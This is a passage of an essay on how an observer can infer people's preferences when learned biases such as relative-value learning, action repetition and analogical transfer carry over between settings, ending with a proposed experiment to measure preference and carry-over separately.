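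This suggests that the bias is less a fixed defect than a response to what people think they will have to do. The bias changes in a sensible direction, which supports modelling people's limits, but the change counts against using the same value of w in different settings. An observer would need to know what comparisons the person expected to make while learning. Someone who has only compared brands within one shop may have learned quite different values from someone who shops around.

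### Goals and repetition

Researchers also disagree about why people prefer the 0.75 symbol. Molinaro and Collins suggest that choosing the best available option is rewarding in itself. In their model, people learn from a mixture of the points they win and a bonus for choosing that option. This model was the best fit for about 34 percent of the people in the 2021 data, compared with 19 percent for the model that rescales rewards within each pair.

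On this account, the person did get extra satisfaction from choosing the 0.75 symbol during training, because it was the right answer. Her mistake is to expect the same satisfaction in a new pair, where that symbol is no longer the right answer. An observer that ignored her goal would attribute the satisfaction to the symbol itself. Whether to count this satisfaction among her preferences is a normative question, like whether to count the auction players' possible pleasure in winning.

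Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose a simpler explanation, that people learn the values correctly but also become more inclined to choose whatever they have often chosen before. People choose the better symbol in a pair more often, so they carry a stronger habit of choosing it into the next setting.

In one test, two symbols each won 70 percent of the time. One had appeared beside a symbol that won about 50 percent of the time, and the other beside a much worse one. When people had to choose between the two, 73 percent chose the one that had appeared beside the much worse symbol. Both explanations predict this, since that symbol had looked better by comparison and people had also chosen it more often.

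In a second test, people saw the closely matched pair 50 times and the other pair only 30 times. This time, just 29 percent chose the symbol from the less frequent pair. The researchers had also made that symbol's partner less bad, but this should only weaken the effect of relative values, not reverse it, so repetition explains the reversal more naturally. Even so, in the first test a relative-value model was the best fit for about as many individuals (44 percent) as the repetition model (43 percent), so people may differ in what they carry over.

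Asking people to rate the symbols might not settle the matter, because participants also tended to give higher ratings to symbols they had chosen more often, even when the payoffs were equal.

### Knowledge that people fail to use

The symbol experiments show people applying old values where they don't fit. People can also fail to use knowledge that would help them.

In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also harm the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had first read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that converge on it. As *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* recounts, these people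 struggled to use the story unless the researchers hinted that it was relevant.

*The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* reports a more recent version of the experiment. People rarely used the story to solve the tumour problem before they were given a hint. After the hint, 34 percent of those who had understood the story solved the problem if the story spelled out the spatial layout, and 15 percent if it didn't. Most people therefore failed even when they had the relevant knowledge and knew they should use it. *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer* reports a similar result for riddles. People solved 15.6 percent of them without preparation, and 34 percent after working on a riddle with the same underlying trick and, if they failed, seeing its solution.

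Suppose someone explains the general's plan perfectly and then proposes a single strong ray. An observer that assumes her competence has carried over will conclude that she doesn't mind harming healthy tissue. A hint can expose this error because it changes what she thinks of without telling her what to want. If she then switches to several weak rays, she cared about the tissue all along. If she doesn't, the observer learns much less, since she may still not see how the story applies.

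Carry-over is more likely when a new problem reminds people of an earlier one, and the review *Knowledge Representations* explains that superficial resemblance can prompt this. Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint after two stories with the same solution, especially if the stories differed superficially. Varied experience seems to help people separate the general idea from the details, so an observer might expect more carry-over from someone who has met a problem in several forms.

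### When learning does carry over

Learning carries over better in a task with a virtual lock. People enter a virtual room with a door and seven levers, only some of which help open it. On each attempt they move two levers and try the door, and they have 30 attempts to find three combinations that work. In some rooms, one lever unlocks three others, any of which then releases the door. In other rooms, any of three levers unlocks a fourth, which releases the door.

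*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results that Mark Edmonds and others collected in 2018. People new to the task needed an average of 20.66 attempts. After experience with a room that had the same causal structure but different lever positions and colours, they needed 13.85, about a third fewer.

Part of that gain could have come from general practice with levers and doors. But people also found their first solution in the new room faster, before they had any successful example from that room to build on. Xiang and colleagues gave four AI models from late 2025 written solutions from an earlier room. If the models improved at all, they did so only after finding a first solution in the new room. The total number of attempts may therefore not show when previous knowledge starts to help.

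The rooms resemble each other far more than a fortress resembles a tumour, which probably explains much of the difference in carry-over. Successful carry-over can also mislead an observer. If the observer expects a person to be as slow in the second room as in the first, it may conclude from her speed that she wants to open this door more, when she is faster because of what she has learned. The observer made a similar mistake in the tumour problem when it took a lack of insight for indifference.

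### Biases as solutions for ancestral environments

An observer that can't assume constant errors needs some way to predict how they will change. One proposal is to treat biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. It builds on resource rationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann discuss how it might work in principle:

1. The observer starts with a range of environments like those in which humans evolved.
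2. It works out which planner would do best there, given limited computation.
3. It uses that planner as its starting assumption about people today.

The tendency to learn relative values may well be inherited. Juechems and colleagues describe an animal that feeds at patches worth 5 and 6 in one place and 20 and 21 in another. If it only ever chooses between neighbouring patches, it needs to remember only which is better, and this lets it tell 5 from 6 as easily as 20 from 21. The shortcut fails only if the animal has to choose between the 6 and the 20. The similar results across 11 countries fit an inherited origin. So does a study described by Bordeaux Neurocampus, a French neuroscience institute, in which both humans and rats overvalued options that had been the best in their original setting.

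Armstrong and Mindermann object that human goals differ from evolution's. This matters for the second step, which needs a reward function because a planner's quality can only be judged against a goal. If the observer uses reproductive success as the reward, it will treat a couple's use of contraception as an error. Using what people want instead would assume the answer the observer is trying to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann also think the calculation would be extremely difficult in practice.

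The objection is weaker against relative values than against many other biases. Remembering which patch is better saves effort whether the animal wants food, water or anything else, so the observer can predict the shortcut without knowing the goal. A craving for sugar is harder to interpret. It may once have helped people survive, but an observer can't infer from that whether someone who eats cake today is pursuing an outdated means to health or simply enjoying cake.

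Participants in Juechems and colleagues' study changed how they learned values after one round of a new task, which humans' evolutionary past can't explain by itself. A record of the settings a person has recently learned in may therefore be more useful than a theory of the settings in which humans evolved, and it is easier to check.

### Measuring carry-over and preference separately

An experiment could separate the two by randomising what people learn about an option. Suppose people sometimes win chocolate when they choose symbol X and sometimes win crisps when they choose symbol Y.

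1. Half the participants learn about X beside a worse chocolate symbol and Y beside a better crisps symbol. The other half learn about X beside a better chocolate symbol and Y beside a worse crisps symbol. The computer makes some of the choices compulsory, so that everyone chooses X and Y equally often and repetition can't explain a difference.
2. Everyone chooses between X and Y several times without seeing the results.
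3. Everyone makes the same choice again with the prizes and odds written on cards.

Let p be the average preference for X over Y, and c the effect of what people carry over from training, both including β. In the second step:

X was the better of its pair: ln(P(X) / P(Y)) = p + c

X was the worse of its pair: ln(P(X) / P(Y)) = p − c

If the first group chooses X 73 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, p and c are both about 0.5. With the cards, both groups should then choose X about 62 percent of the time. If the two groups choose X at the same rate but that rate isn't close to 62 percent, the cards themselves may be distorting the choices.

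The researchers could estimate p and c separately for each person by training everyone on two sets of symbols, one in each arrangement. They could repeat the experiment with a different task, such as choosing routes through a simulated town. If people with a large c in one task also have a large c in the other, an observer can reasonably pool their behaviour from both tasks. If the correlation is close to zero, the observer will have to measure carry-over separately in each setting.

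The equations assume that the random choice of training partner affects only what people learn, not what they like. The cards partly test this assumption. If people can read exactly what both symbols offer and still prefer the one that was the better of its pair in training, the training may have changed their preferences, and p would no longer describe preferences people had before the experiment.
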